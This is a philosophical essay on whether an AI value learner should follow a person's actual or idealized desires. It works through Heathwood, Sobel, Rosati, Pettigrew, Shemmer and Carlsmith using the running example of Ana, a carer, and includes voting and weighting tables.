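The theory can't give special weight to Ana's disapproval. If someone says that a desire conflicts with a person's "true self", Heathwood replies that this can only mean it conflicts with many of her other desires. Ana's wish not to want the videos then counts as one more desire, much as Watson said a second-order volition would, and a strong enough craving can outweigh it.

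Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows a problem with measuring how well off someone is by adding up their satisfied desires. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. You will always have a supply, and neither the desire nor the dose will be pleasant or painful. Your total of satisfied desires would rise every day, yet it is hard to believe that accepting the offer would benefit you.

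*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) answers this by distinguishing two senses of wanting. A person may be merely disposed to try to get something, or it may genuinely appeal to her, and Heathwood holds that only the second kind of desire affects her welfare. He applies the distinction to a smoker who gives up for a month. At every moment the smoker most wants not to smoke and doesn't, so the simple theory implies that the month is good for him, although he would hate to live through it again. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. An idealizer can say that he wouldn't have wanted to abstain if he had known about the aneurysm. Heathwood says instead that abstaining never appealed to him in the sense that matters. Similarly, an evening when Ana grits her teeth and puts the phone down may not be a good evening for her, even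 if it leads to a better morning.

This makes a value learner's job harder, because Ana's log records what she was disposed to do and not whether it appealed to her. It also means Heathwood has to explain why some actual desires don't count. Enoch asked the same of other philosophers who count only some actual desires, and said that their problem was exactly analogous to the idealizers'. Someone who excludes the desire for a charger can answer that Ana doesn't want the charger for itself. Sobel gives a similar answer, that a misinformed person doesn't want the thing as it really is. Both answers discount a desire because its object isn't quite what the person is after, so it is difficult to accept one and dismiss the other as arbitrary.

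Eden Lin also argues that subjectivists don't need to idealize, in a 2019 paper that he summarises in *Philosopher Spotlight* (Lin 2021). He rejects subjectivism himself, because nearly every version has implausible implications about the welfare of newborn babies. He thinks it more likely that several things are good for people, and that at least one of them needn't involve their attitudes. But he expects something like getting what one wants to be also one of them, so even someone who rejects subjectivism has to decide which desires count.

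The idealizers' best remaining point may be that a person can be wrong about what to value. *On the limits of idealized values* gives this as a key aim of the approach. Heathwood can say that Ana would be better off with other desires, but only because they would bring her more satisfaction. If she suspects that she cares about the wrong things, and that a life spent getting them would still be a mistake, she is asking something that the sum doesn't address. (Heathwood would reply that she is then asking about her achievements or her character, not her welfare.)

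### Desires that shrink to fit

Adaptive preferences are desires that have become more modest because a person's options are poor. Ana used to want a free afternoon each week, but after two years of caring for her parent she no longer does. Many subjectivists have treated such cases as a reason to idealize desires, because if only actual desires count, Ana seems to lose nothing by never having an afternoon off.

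Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues instead that these cases count against idealizing. He thinks we shouldn't erase or replace adapted desires by appealing to ideal conditions, such as full autonomy, and that a theory of actual desires can explain why a person's well-being isn't limited to satisfying the desires she already has. His 2016 paper suggests a way to explain this. We can compare the desires someone has with others she could acquire, and count what she would lose by changing as well as what she would gain.

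Suppose the desires Ana satisfies in her present week have a total strength of 6. A respite carer then starts coming on Thursdays, which lets Ana go to the park. She finds that she very much wants to be there, and satisfying this new desire, of strength 5, raises her total to 11. The carer benefits her even though she didn't want one beforehand, and we don't have to suppose that she secretly did.

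Idealizing Ana's desires by adding information might help her less. She already knows what a free afternoon is like, and she may have stopped wanting one because she knows she can't have it. A designer who wants to restore that desire must change more than her beliefs, perhaps by asking what she would want if her circumstances had never worn her down. That version of Ana may have no interest in the half hour of dog videos that the actual Ana has come to look forward to. Replacing the actual Ana's desires with that version's would treat one of her few pleasures as worthless.

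Appealing to actual desires doesn't resolve every such case, though. If Ana has adapted so thoroughly that she would spend Thursday in the park feeling guilty and wishing she were at home, the afternoon doesn't benefit her, at least at first. Her score also rises if she simply stops wanting the afternoon. While she wanted it and couldn't have it, the frustrated desire lowered her score by 5 a week, and that loss ended when the desire did. The theory therefore implies that, when no carer is available, she is better off learning to do without. A friend might sensibly give her that advice, but it would seem less reasonable from the agency that had turned down her application for a carer.

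Enoch later argued that the source of an adaptation matters. When injustice shapes a person's preferences, he says, they are less autonomous, and this affects both her well-being and the strength of the reasons against interfering. Two carers could then have the same reduced desires but different moral claims, if one carer's desires shrank because an agency unjustly refused her help and the other's because her parent's illness takes up the whole week. A system that looked only at their desires would miss the difference. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, finds little consensus on what makes such preferences a problem, and describes Dorsey's view that something other than adaptation always explains what has gone wrong. Perhaps the problem in Ana's case is just that she has no time to herself, and it would be the same problem if she still minded.

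### Correcting beliefs about means

Even under Heathwood's theory, an AI can still correct a person's mistakes about how to get what he wants. Lemaire distinguishes two kinds of ill-informed desire. Someone who wants to drink from a glass that contains petrol is wrong about what will quench his thirst. The young man who longs to be a philosopher may have no mistaken beliefs about how to become one, but he is wrong about what being one is like. A theory of actual desires can treat drinking the petrol as a bad means to something the drinker wants, so an AI can take the glass away or tell him what is in it without improving his desires.

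An AI that did only this would need far less than CEV does. It would have to know what Ana wants for its own sake and which actions would get it for her. It would not have to predict how she would change if she thought faster or had grown up in better company, or decide which of those changes to trust. It also would not have to choose among rival idealizations, a choice that no agreed standard settles. And it could usually correct her desires by telling her something that the actual Ana could then check.

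| Ana's situation | Does correcting her beliefs about means settle it? |
|---|---|
| She watches in order to relax, but the videos make her more tense | Yes, she needs something that does relax her |
| She wants to be rested for a nine o'clock start, but she has to leave at seven | Yes, she needs the right time |
| Claude writes her messages to her sister, who feels hurt by them | Yes, if what she wants is to stay close to her sister |
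| She knows how tired she will be and still wants the next video, while wishing she didn't | No, she has made no mistake about means |
| She longs for a month alone and would hate it | No, she is wrong about the end itself |
| She no longer wants a free afternoon | No, she may have no false belief at all |

Heathwood's sum helps with some of the remaining cases. It can include both tonight's video and tomorrow's tiredness, as well as the satisfaction Ana would get from a Thursday in the park or the misery of the second week alone. To calculate it, a system must predict what Ana will actually want later, including in lives she may not choose. This is difficult, but the system can check some of its predictions, for example by forecasting on Monday night how she will feel on Tuesday and then asking her. It can't check in this way a prediction of what she would want if she had lived every possible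 life.

The sum does not determine whether Ana's disapproval of her craving should count for more than the craving's strength. An app that corrects her means must still distinguish them from her ends. If she simply likes the videos, steering her towards something more relaxing would take away something she wants for its own sake. At midnight, even she may not know whether she is watching to relax or because she likes the videos.

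## Whether one advisor can compare every possible life

Fifteen years before he defended informed desires against Enoch, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) that appealing to *fully* informed desires is unworkable. His premises are that some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

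Suppose Ana could have stayed in the village where she grew up or moved to Paris and become a chef. She might not be able to work out from facts about the village how contented she would be there, and part of that contentment might come from never having lived anywhere else. An advisor who has already spent forty years in Paris can't experience the village that way. If the advisor lives in the village first, a lifetime of quiet may affect how she experiences Paris.

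*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives another example of what goes wrong if the advisor remembers each life when she begins the next. If every life she tries includes 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination can shock her only once.

Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, and lives the next without knowing that she has lived any other. After the last life, she recovers all her memories and decides which life she would want for Ana. Campbell compares this to having a dream that seems real while it lasts and remembering it vividly on waking.

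### Why the advice might still be unreliable

An advisor who remembers a life may judge it differently from someone living it. When her memories return, she remembers being content in the village, but she also remembers Paris and thousands of other lives, and all of them have shaped her values. The village may now seem dull to her. That could be because she has learned that it is dull, or because she can no longer appreciate it.

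Recovering the memories could also drive the advisor mad. Some of Ana's possible lives contain years of pain or confusion, and remembering all of them at once might overwhelm anyone. A theorist can require the advisor to stay sane, but Ana would then have no advisor if everyone similar enough to speak for her would go mad.

Even a sane advisor with perfect recall has to be a version of Ana at some particular age. Ana's values at 25 differ from her values at 65, so informing her at each age may produce two advisors who disagree. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Choosing the advisor based on Ana at 45 seems arbitrary. Campbell points out that choosing Ana at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, would produce even more advisors, because she has many possible futures and each ends with a different version of her.

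A person's choice can also determine which preferences she ends up with. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. She can't decide by consulting her later preferences, because she will prefer whichever option she turned down.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor who has known near-perfect lives might find Ana's life so limited that she thinks Ana would be better off dead. People might judge life after a severe brain injury in the same way, by comparing it with life before the injury instead of asking whether it is worth living. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a milder case of rising standards. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards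 so much that she would then wish she hadn't written it.

### An advisor with no character of her own

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of an advisor who can compare every possible life is incoherent. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, Rosati contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Someone who tries licorice and then peach has the same tastes throughout and can use them to compare the two. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of stubborn insensitivity to them, she must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change her character to suit each one, and would have no character of her own on which to base a preference between them.

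Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved this. He thinks she shows that trying to imagine the advisor leads to awkward problems, not that the advisor is impossible. Campbell thinks the argument demands too much accuracy. Nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment, but that need not prevent a comparison. People compare the separate tastes of chocolate and strawberry without fully appreciating both at once.

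Campbell's own advisor can revisit any two lives as often as she likes. She gives two points to the better one, or one point to each if she can't tell which is better. Suppose she can't decide between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. Then X gets three points, Y two and Z one, which gives a usable ranking even though she couldn't decide two of the three comparisons.

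But Campbell's advisor ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside. Campbell allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he expects that most people's idealized selves wouldn't want that life for them. An advisor needs values of her own to decide which life to want, and Rosati thinks the advisor has lost hers. Campbell's reply therefore works better for a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, than for Railton.

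Norlin suggests a smaller change to the theory. Rosati's argument applies to an advisor who knows everything about her options, but Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account on which the advisor knows only as much as the person is *capable* of knowing. This would bring the theory closer to Fumagalli's informed preferences. Ana can compare half an hour of videos with two hours, because she would be much the same person after either evening. But she might be unable to compare life as a nun with life as a mercenary, and an account that limits the advisor's information could leave those two lives unranked.

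### Judging lives without living them

Yudkowsky questions whether the advisor has to live the lives. In his reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson, he proposes that an AI build an abstract model of what Ana might experience in each life. The model has to be abstract because simulating a life in full detail might create a person who really lives it. An AI that examines such models has no lost memories to recover and no obvious reason to go mad.

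The AI doesn't need to share the attitudes of the people it models. Yudkowsky would have it evaluate each possible future by a person's present values, including how much the person now cares about acquiring new desires and satisfying them. This is meant to keep the enthusiasm the person would feel for heroin as an addict from counting in heroin's favour.

Judging by present values gives the right answer about heroin, but it could also rule out lives that people would be glad to have chosen. Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, and he had seen some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. An AI that judged by his present values would count the lost evenings in full but count his future love for the child only as far as he cares about it now. The parent's love and the addict's enthusiasm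 both result from the life in question, so the AI needs some way to tell which to trust. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal moves this problem to another part of the theory without solving it. He also doesn't know how an AI could model conscious experiences accurately without producing any.

Yudkowsky has a more complete answer to the advisor who would rather Ana were dead. He attributes the advisor's reaction to loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisor's life is worth 100, Ana's is worth 10 and death is worth 0. Compared with the advisor's life, Ana's is a loss of 90, which feels like −180. This seems worse than death if death still counts as 0. But by the same comparison, death is a loss of 100 and feels like −200, so Ana's life is still better. Yudkowsky would have the AI convert feelings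 of gain and loss into consistent values for outcomes before comparing them.

The conversion removes an inconsistency, but the advisor's standards may also have risen, as Cheragh's would. The conversion can't correct for this if the advisor consistently rates Ana's life below 0. The AI would have to go back to Ana's own standards, which means trusting Ana's present values over the advisor's wider experience.

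### A parliament of Anas

Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that Ana has many voices and propose that they negotiate in a parliament, a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates versions of Ana, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appoints some of them as delegates, who vote and make trades to turn the many voices into one decision. Each delegate lives only one life, so none of them needs amnesia, and the objections about recall and madness don't apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson conclude that the model escapes three of Sobel's objections but perhaps not the fourth, since delegates who have had much better lives may still look down on Ana's.

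They acknowledge some drawbacks. No delegate has lived all the other lives, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own. If most of Ana's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random would put insane delegates in charge. And if the simulations are detailed enough, the delegates may be people to whom the AI's designers have obligations.

The parliament also needs a procedure for reaching decisions. Suppose its three delegates come from Ana at 25, 45 and 65, and have to decide whether she should build her life around a career, a family or art. They score each life out of ten:

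| Delegate | Career | Family | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ana at 45 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Ana at 65 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 16 |

Majority voting has no winner, because career beats family, family beats art, and art beats career, each by two votes to one. If the delegates vote in rounds, whoever sets the order decides the result. Art wins if career faces family first, and career wins if family faces art first. Giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third leaves every life tied at six.

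This is an instance of a general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions that all seem reasonable: it respects unanimous preferences, it doesn't let one voter always decide, and its ordering of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two. Pettigrew would give up the last condition if rankings were all we had, because the position of other options gives a rough idea of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. But he thinks it is better to use the strengths of preferences directly when we have them. If the delegates add up their scores, career wins with 17.

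The delegates might bargain instead. Suppose each of them gives a 5 to a compromise life with a part-time job, one child and painting at weekends. Its total of 15 doesn't beat the career's total. But under the Nash bargaining rule, which is standard in game theory, the delegates multiply together their gains over what they would get if the talks failed, and choose the option with the highest product. If failure would leave Ana drifting, which all three delegates rate at 0, the compromise scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Each of the other lives scores 0, because one delegate gains nothing from it.

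The result changes if failure to agree would leave Ana in a life built around her career. The delegates from ages 25 and 65 would get 10 and 7 from that life, so they would refuse a compromise worth only 5 to each, and she would keep the career. Somebody therefore has to choose both the bargaining rule and the fallback, and the delegates can't make that choice by voting unless they already have a voting rule.

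### How much each self should count

Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average of the scores that a person's past, present and future selves would give. With equal weights, career wins. If Ana at 45 gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, family wins with 6.25, against 5.5 for art and 4.25 for career. If Ana at 65 gets half instead, art wins with 6.5, against 6 for career and 3.75 for family.

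His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and if she joins the police, she will come to rate police work at 10. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has the rest (ignoring her past selves), police work scores

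3*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

and conservation scores 5 whatever the weight, because that job wouldn't change her values. Police work comes out ahead if *w* is below 5/7, or about 71%. So even if Aneri gives her present self twice as much weight as her future self, she should join the police.

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on these weights, but he discusses considerations a person might use to set them. Most concern how closely she is connected to her other selves. For instance, she might give more weight to a future self who shares her memories or her values.

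Pettigrew thinks that desires a person no longer has can still count, though many philosophers, including Brandt, disagree. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, and she gave up time with her friends to practise and to study. Then she lost interest in music and got a place to study physics, which she couldn't have done without that studying. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother put her own interests aside to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's wishes some weight. Pettigrew thinks it is also reasonable for Blandine to give weight to the past selves whose sacrifices benefited her, and that people are sometimes obliged to do so.

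Someone might object that Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is like a group made up of her selves at different times, and that her earlier selves never changed their minds either, because they still held their values when they stopped existing. A person who doesn't think of herself as a group has less reason to accept this reply, and perhaps less reason to accept the verdict of a parliament of her selves.

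We can also treat a life as a group of selves without adding up how well each of them fares. *Well-Being and Time* argues that the value of a period in someone's life depends on the order of its events, so it matters whether the life improves or declines. A total of how Ana is faring at each moment would miss this. Pettigrew's method can include it because each self scores the whole life, not only her own part. For example, Ana at 65 can give extra points to a life that began badly and got better.

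A weighted average makes sense only if all the scores are on the same scale, just as temperatures must all be in Celsius or all in Fahrenheit before they are averaged. Each delegate gives 0 to her worst option and 10 to her best, but Pettigrew rejects this way of setting a common scale. Under it, someone who imagined a worse torture than before would have to give a lemon ice cream a higher score, although he wouldn't like it any more. If Ana at 45 cares twice as much about the decision as the other delegates, her scores should be 0, 20 and 12. With equal weights, family then wins with 25, against 22 for art and 17 for career.

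Pettigrew proposes that a person set the scale by comparing differences in value. Aneri, now a police officer, might judge that the value she places on a life in the police has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between a life with chocolate ice cream and a less preferred one with vanilla. Two such comparisons are enough to put her earlier and later scores on one scale. This is much easier than recalling a whole life, but she still has to remember how much she used to value things, and Sobel worried that people remember their earlier outlooks from the viewpoint of their present ones. Making these comparisons is even harder for two delegates who have lived separate lives, because neither can remember being the other.

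### What matters to a system that can be slightly wrong

An AI that only has to be approximately right can ignore some of these problems. If Ana is deciding how late to stay up, the AI doesn't need an advisor who can appreciate the lives of both the nun and the mercenary. It can also work from predictions of her experiences, without creating an advisor who has to remember them.

The AI's data can still contain distorted memories. To predict how Ana would like village life, the AI might learn from people who left a village for a city and describe the village as they remember it now. Collecting more such reports wouldn't remove the bias. Reports that people wrote while still living in the village would be better evidence, although those people couldn't compare it with the city.

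Better data can't solve the problem of choosing weights. Even if the AI knew every delegate's scores exactly, whether it recommended a career, a family or art would depend on how much each delegate counted. But it could check whether its recommendation changes across a reasonable range of weights. If Ana has to drive her parent to the hospital at six, all three delegates might agree that she shouldn't watch videos until two, and the weights wouldn't matter. When the recommendation does change, the AI could show Ana where her possible selves disagree and let her decide. This would fit Pettigrew's account, in which the decision-maker sets the weights.

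Pettigrew also notes that the result can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He therefore requires a description that covers everything any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. No AI will have such a complete description for Ana. An AI could instead add details one at a time and see whether its recommendation changes, but an eleventh detail might change a recommendation that the first ten did not.

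Approximate accuracy is least reassuring when the advisor concludes that someone would be better off dead. If a method makes this mistake once in a million cases, and a hundred million people each use it once, it will give about a hundred of them that advice. Designers could forbid an AI to act on such a conclusion, but they would then be relying on their own judgement instead of the advisor's. The ban would also miss milder contempt for how a person lives. An advisor who has known far better ways to spend an evening might see no value in Ana's half hour of funny dog videos.

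## Why an actual person should accept an ideal self's advice

Suppose an advisor has compared all of Ana's possible lives without going mad or coming to despise any of them. The advisor wants Ana to give up the dog videos and spend the half hour learning the cello. Ana has never cared for music. She might accept that the advisor knows everything and is in some sense a version of her, and still not see why the advisor's wishes should decide how she spends her evenings.

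### What a person could care about

Many philosophers hold that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects in some way with what she cares about, or could care about. This internalist requirement is a major reason for basing a person's good on her desires, and it motivates Railton's remark about an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) gives the example of Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her drained and depressed. She sees no value in it and does it only to earn a living. If her friends told her that writing was good for her in itself, it would be very hard to believe them.

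The requirement is harder to apply to advice, which often concerns goods that a person doesn't have yet. We don't expect Ana, for example, to love the cello before she has tried it. Rosati therefore gives the requirement two parts. As Hawkins explains them, learning the cello is good for Ana only if she would want her actual self to learn it if she were judging under ideal conditions and about to take her actual self's place. Ana must also care what she would want under those conditions when she is in her ordinary state of mind, awake, sober and reasonably calm, though she needn't have any interest in the cello itself.

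### An advisor with different concerns

Rosati argued in 1995 that full-information accounts fail this requirement. Becoming fully informed can change someone so much that she need not accept her informed self as an authority. In Norlin's summary of the argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to feel for her friends to know how much this hurts them. But the woman lacks that sympathy, and learning that a more sympathetic version of her would want her to be tactful may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no obligation to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

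Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. Many people seem to care what a wiser version of themselves would say, as when they ask whether they will regret something. But they normally assume that the wiser self still wants roughly what they want and just knows more about how to get it. Rosati's argument is a reason to doubt that assumption.

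Shemmer reports that Rosati would accept an informed self's authority, even if it were not the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addressed the concerns that made the person look for a better point of view. If Ana wonders whether her evenings leave her rested enough to look after her parent, an advisor who answers that question has some authority for her, and more than one who has lost interest in it and wants to discuss the cello. Rosati also worries that becoming informed could give someone repugnant traits. After thousands of lives, an advisor might have become callous.

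Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, explains that it is difficult to require the advisor to have a good character because there is no test for correct character in the way that truth is the test for correct belief. He writes that a life of meditation might appeal to him if he became more spiritual, and that he might leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly. To call either trait the correct one, a theorist already needs a view about which life is better, but the advisor was supposed to supply that view. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thought that someone could hear that an ideal observer disagreed with him and reply "So what?" without showing contempt for reason.

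### When more information makes the desires less her own

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, summarises a related argument by Don Loeb, also from 1995, that no full-information account can meet both of the demands it is supposed to meet. The first is that a person's good must depend substantially on what she desires, and the second is that it must also depend on how much she knows and how well she can combine that knowledge.

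Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy does well on the first demand, because the desires it produces are recognisably Ana's own responses to the facts available in her time. But her late nights might be doing harm that no scientist has discovered, or harm whose explanation she could never follow. Such harm surely matters to her good, and Brandt's procedure leaves it out. Railton's advisor would know about it. But Railton gives the advisor such extraordinary powers that the desires belong to an enhanced Ana, and the theory can less easily explain why the ordinary Ana would pursue her own good.

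The two demands conflict only when taking in new information would change what Ana cares about, as living a cellist's life probably would. If she learns that she has to leave at seven instead of nine, she changes her plans but still cares about the same things. Loeb's argument is therefore stronger against an extrapolation that gives her new experiences than against one that corrects her timetable.

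### Advice that a person could reasonably accept

Even an advisor of good character needs some way to get from what she wants for herself to what she wants for Ana. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion, though someone equally informed and rational could have remained an unbeliever. The convert now wants his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so just because he had heard about this wish. Full information and good reasoning therefore don't settle what an advisor should want for the actual person.

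The advisor needs some further standard, but using benevolence would make the definition circular. Shemmer finds the same fault with a more modest rule, that the advisor should want for Ana whatever the advisor wants for herself, except anything Ana wouldn't enjoy. Under this rule, an advisor with a trained palate wouldn't recommend expensive wine to someone who couldn't appreciate it. That seems sensible, but the rule relies on the notion of pleasure, which Shemmer thinks a desire-based theory is supposed to explain.

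Shemmer proposes two tests instead. The test of reasonableness requires the advisor to have good reason to want Ana to have a particular desire. The test of minimal autonomy forbids advice that Ana could not, even in principle, reasonably accept. She doesn't have to understand the justification herself, as long as someone she reasonably trusts could. If no such person could understand it, Shemmer says, the advisor is imposing on her rather than advising her.

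Shemmer argues that a person's informed self must imagine telling him what to want, and may want for him only what he could then rationally adopt. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self can't sensibly want his desire for the drink to simply vanish, because nothing the man knew or planned could explain the change. Imagining the man with complete information doesn't help either, because that would turn him into the informed self, whose good was supposed to differ from his.

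If the glass contains petrol, the advice to put it down passes easily, because the man could have the liquid tested and he wants to live. Roughly, advice passes when evidence that anyone could check connects it to something the person already wants or has good reason to want.

Shemmer thinks that this is the only coherent version of Railton's theory but that it gives the wrong answers in other cases. In one, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest James Bond. It is all right as an action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. Most people would say that a good drama would have been better for him, and his informed self, who has seen the film, agrees. But the man wanted a good action film, and no fact he could have checked would have given him a reason to want a drama instead. So the theory can't say that the drama would have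 been better for him.

In a more serious case, a man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, has come to respect gay people, and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self believes that prejudice is keeping the actual man from being happy, and Shemmer expects his readers to agree. But the actual man would conclude that his informed self was bewitched or out of his mind, so the advice fails the test even though following it would benefit him.

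Shemmer concludes that people must either stop defining a person's good by what an informed self would want or revise their intuitions about cases like these. If they revise their intuitions, a person's good depends on her current desires and on those she has good reason to acquire, given her stable desires and publicly available information.

Shemmer's argument about the film seems too strict, at least for someone designing an AI. People who go to the cinema usually want to enjoy themselves. If an app's last twenty recommendations had turned out well, the man would have a good reason to trust the next one, even if the app couldn't explain why he would prefer a drama. Shemmer would object that this reason appeals to pleasure again, which is a problem for a theory that has to define well-being without mentioning pleasure. But an app that recommends films doesn't have to define well-being.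 A good record would help less with the prejudiced man, who would probably see advice to make gay friends as proof that the app had stopped working.

### Galaxy Joe

The informed selves in Shemmer's cases have seen one more film or met one more person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a much more powerful informed self, and argues that anyone with full information would have to be something like a god. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, computing something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, although the machines probably aren't conscious, and tries comparing it to abstract jazz.

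Suppose Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He understands what is good about the puppies. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be an enormous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that Joe can't appreciate, or he may have turned into an alien who happens to have started out as Joe. If a person's good were independent of his desires, one of these descriptions would be correct whether or not Joe could tell which. But a defender of a full-information account can't appeal to such a fact, because the account makes the informed self's desires the standard.

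Carlsmith also applies the procedure to a dog. Hardly anyone deciding whether to put a sick dog down would ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. Someone who thinks galaxy Joe speaks for Joe has to explain why an enlarged version can speak for a person but not for a dog.

He has more trust in a weaker advisor, an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. When he imagines the ghost building new minds and modifying itself, his trust in it fades. The stronger an extrapolation is, the more it may have discovered that Joe doesn't know, but the harder it is for him to tell whether it still speaks for him. Yudkowsky's measure of distance has the same purpose, since it rises as a result gets harder to explain. (Carlsmith himself thinks that Joe must eventually choose which advisors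 to trust, which raises the question of how anyone could choose a procedure for reflection.)

Galaxy Joe may be right even though Joe can't understand the machines, just as vaccination is good for a toddler who can't understand it. But the toddler's parents can understand it, and she probably will too when she is older. Joe can ask only other minds as strange as galaxy Joe's, so Shemmer's allowance for people whom Joe reasonably trusts is little help.

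### Whether her indifference counts against the advice

One way to defend the advisor is to reject the internalist requirement. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, examines five arguments that Rosati gives for some form of it and finds that none succeeds. He agrees with her that the two-part version is the best way to state the idea, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. If he is right, the cello could be good for Ana even if she cared neither about music nor about her advisor's opinion. This would remove Rosati's objection, but also one of the main reasons for consulting an informed version of Ana's desires, because a theorist could then just list the things that are good for people.

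Hawkins thinks the requirement applies to goods a person has now, as in Samia's case, but not to goods she could have later. One of her examples is Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, Maud's best choice may be to change her religious views, but knowing how much pleasure she would then experience gives her no motivation to do so. Another is Martha, an artist with recurring depression. A medication would free her from the depression and let her have healthy relationships, but it would slightly alter her personality and make her a worse artist. Hawkins supposes that life with the medication would be the best one open to Martha, but sees no reason to expect Martha to want it now.

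This persuasively answers the objection that good advice must appeal to the person who gets it. On Hawkins's view, the cello can be a good choice for Ana even though it bores her, as long as it would lead to things she would respond to positively once she had them. But this is only a necessary condition for a good choice. An addict also responds positively to heroin, and Joe might love the mirrored machines if he had galaxy Joe's brain. Even if the medication were best for Martha, that wouldn't entitle anyone to slip it into her coffee.

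Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers another defense of the advisor. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are already among her motivations. If Ana would like to be someone who reads novels, the extrapolation starts partly from that wish, so an advisor who wants her to read more is appealing to something she already cares about. This reply works well when information helps Ana live up to an ideal she has, but less well when information replaces the ideal. Beaulieu holds that the changes full information brings are beneficial, but someone has to judge whether they are, and galaxy Joe would also call his own changes beneficial.

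Noggle limits the changes instead. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web, with her deepest values and projects at the centre and passing wants at the edge. A person can learn that she isn't allergic to cats, and start to want one, without becoming someone else. But Noggle couldn't identify with a version of himself who had become a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. So he would correct the edges of the web and leave the centre largely alone. Looking after her parent is probably near the centre of Ana's web and the videos near the edge, so an advisor could correct what she believes about the videos but couldn't start by making her indifferent to her parent. When a person's second-order desires conflict with her central ones, Noggle thinks the central ones show who she is.

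There is no sharp line between the centre and the edge, and things at the centre may also need correcting. Noggle discusses Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Others find Randy rude and dogmatic, and he is lonely. Because friendship is also one of his central values, he can use it to question his commitment to selfishness. If he didn't want friends, Noggle would say that whether he should change is a question about what kind of person to be rather than about his well-being, much as choosing between chess and draughts is different from choosing a good move in chess. The distinction is reasonable, but an AI that served only well-being in Noggle's sense would have no grounds for advising a contented bigot to change.

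### Explaining the advice or letting the person refuse

An AI designer can respond to these worries without first deciding what is good for everyone. The system could act on an extrapolation only if the person would accept the result once someone had explained it. Alternatively, it could extrapolate further but let the person refuse whatever it recommends. The policies have different results in the cases above:

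| Case | Act only on what the person would accept once it was explained | Extrapolate further, but let the person refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol in a glass | Takes the glass away | Warns him, and he can insist on drinking |
| James Bond | Books the Bond film | Recommends a drama, and he may try it |
| The prejudiced man | Leaves his desires alone | Suggests that he meet some gay people, and he refuses |
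| Galaxy Joe's world | Creates the puppies | Offers the machines, and Joe may agree without understanding them |

Requiring an explanation gives up many of the benefits that a person can recognise only afterwards. A system couldn't recommend a drama to the man at the cinema unless the requirement accepted a good track record in place of an explanation. And when the system acts without asking, it has to predict whether the person would accept its reasons. Suppose Ana's app changes her settings on 200 evenings a year because it predicts that she would accept its reasons, and it is right 95% of the time. On ten evenings, it imposes a change she would have rejected. If it explains itself each time, she can correct it, but her answer may depend partly on how persuasive the explanation is.

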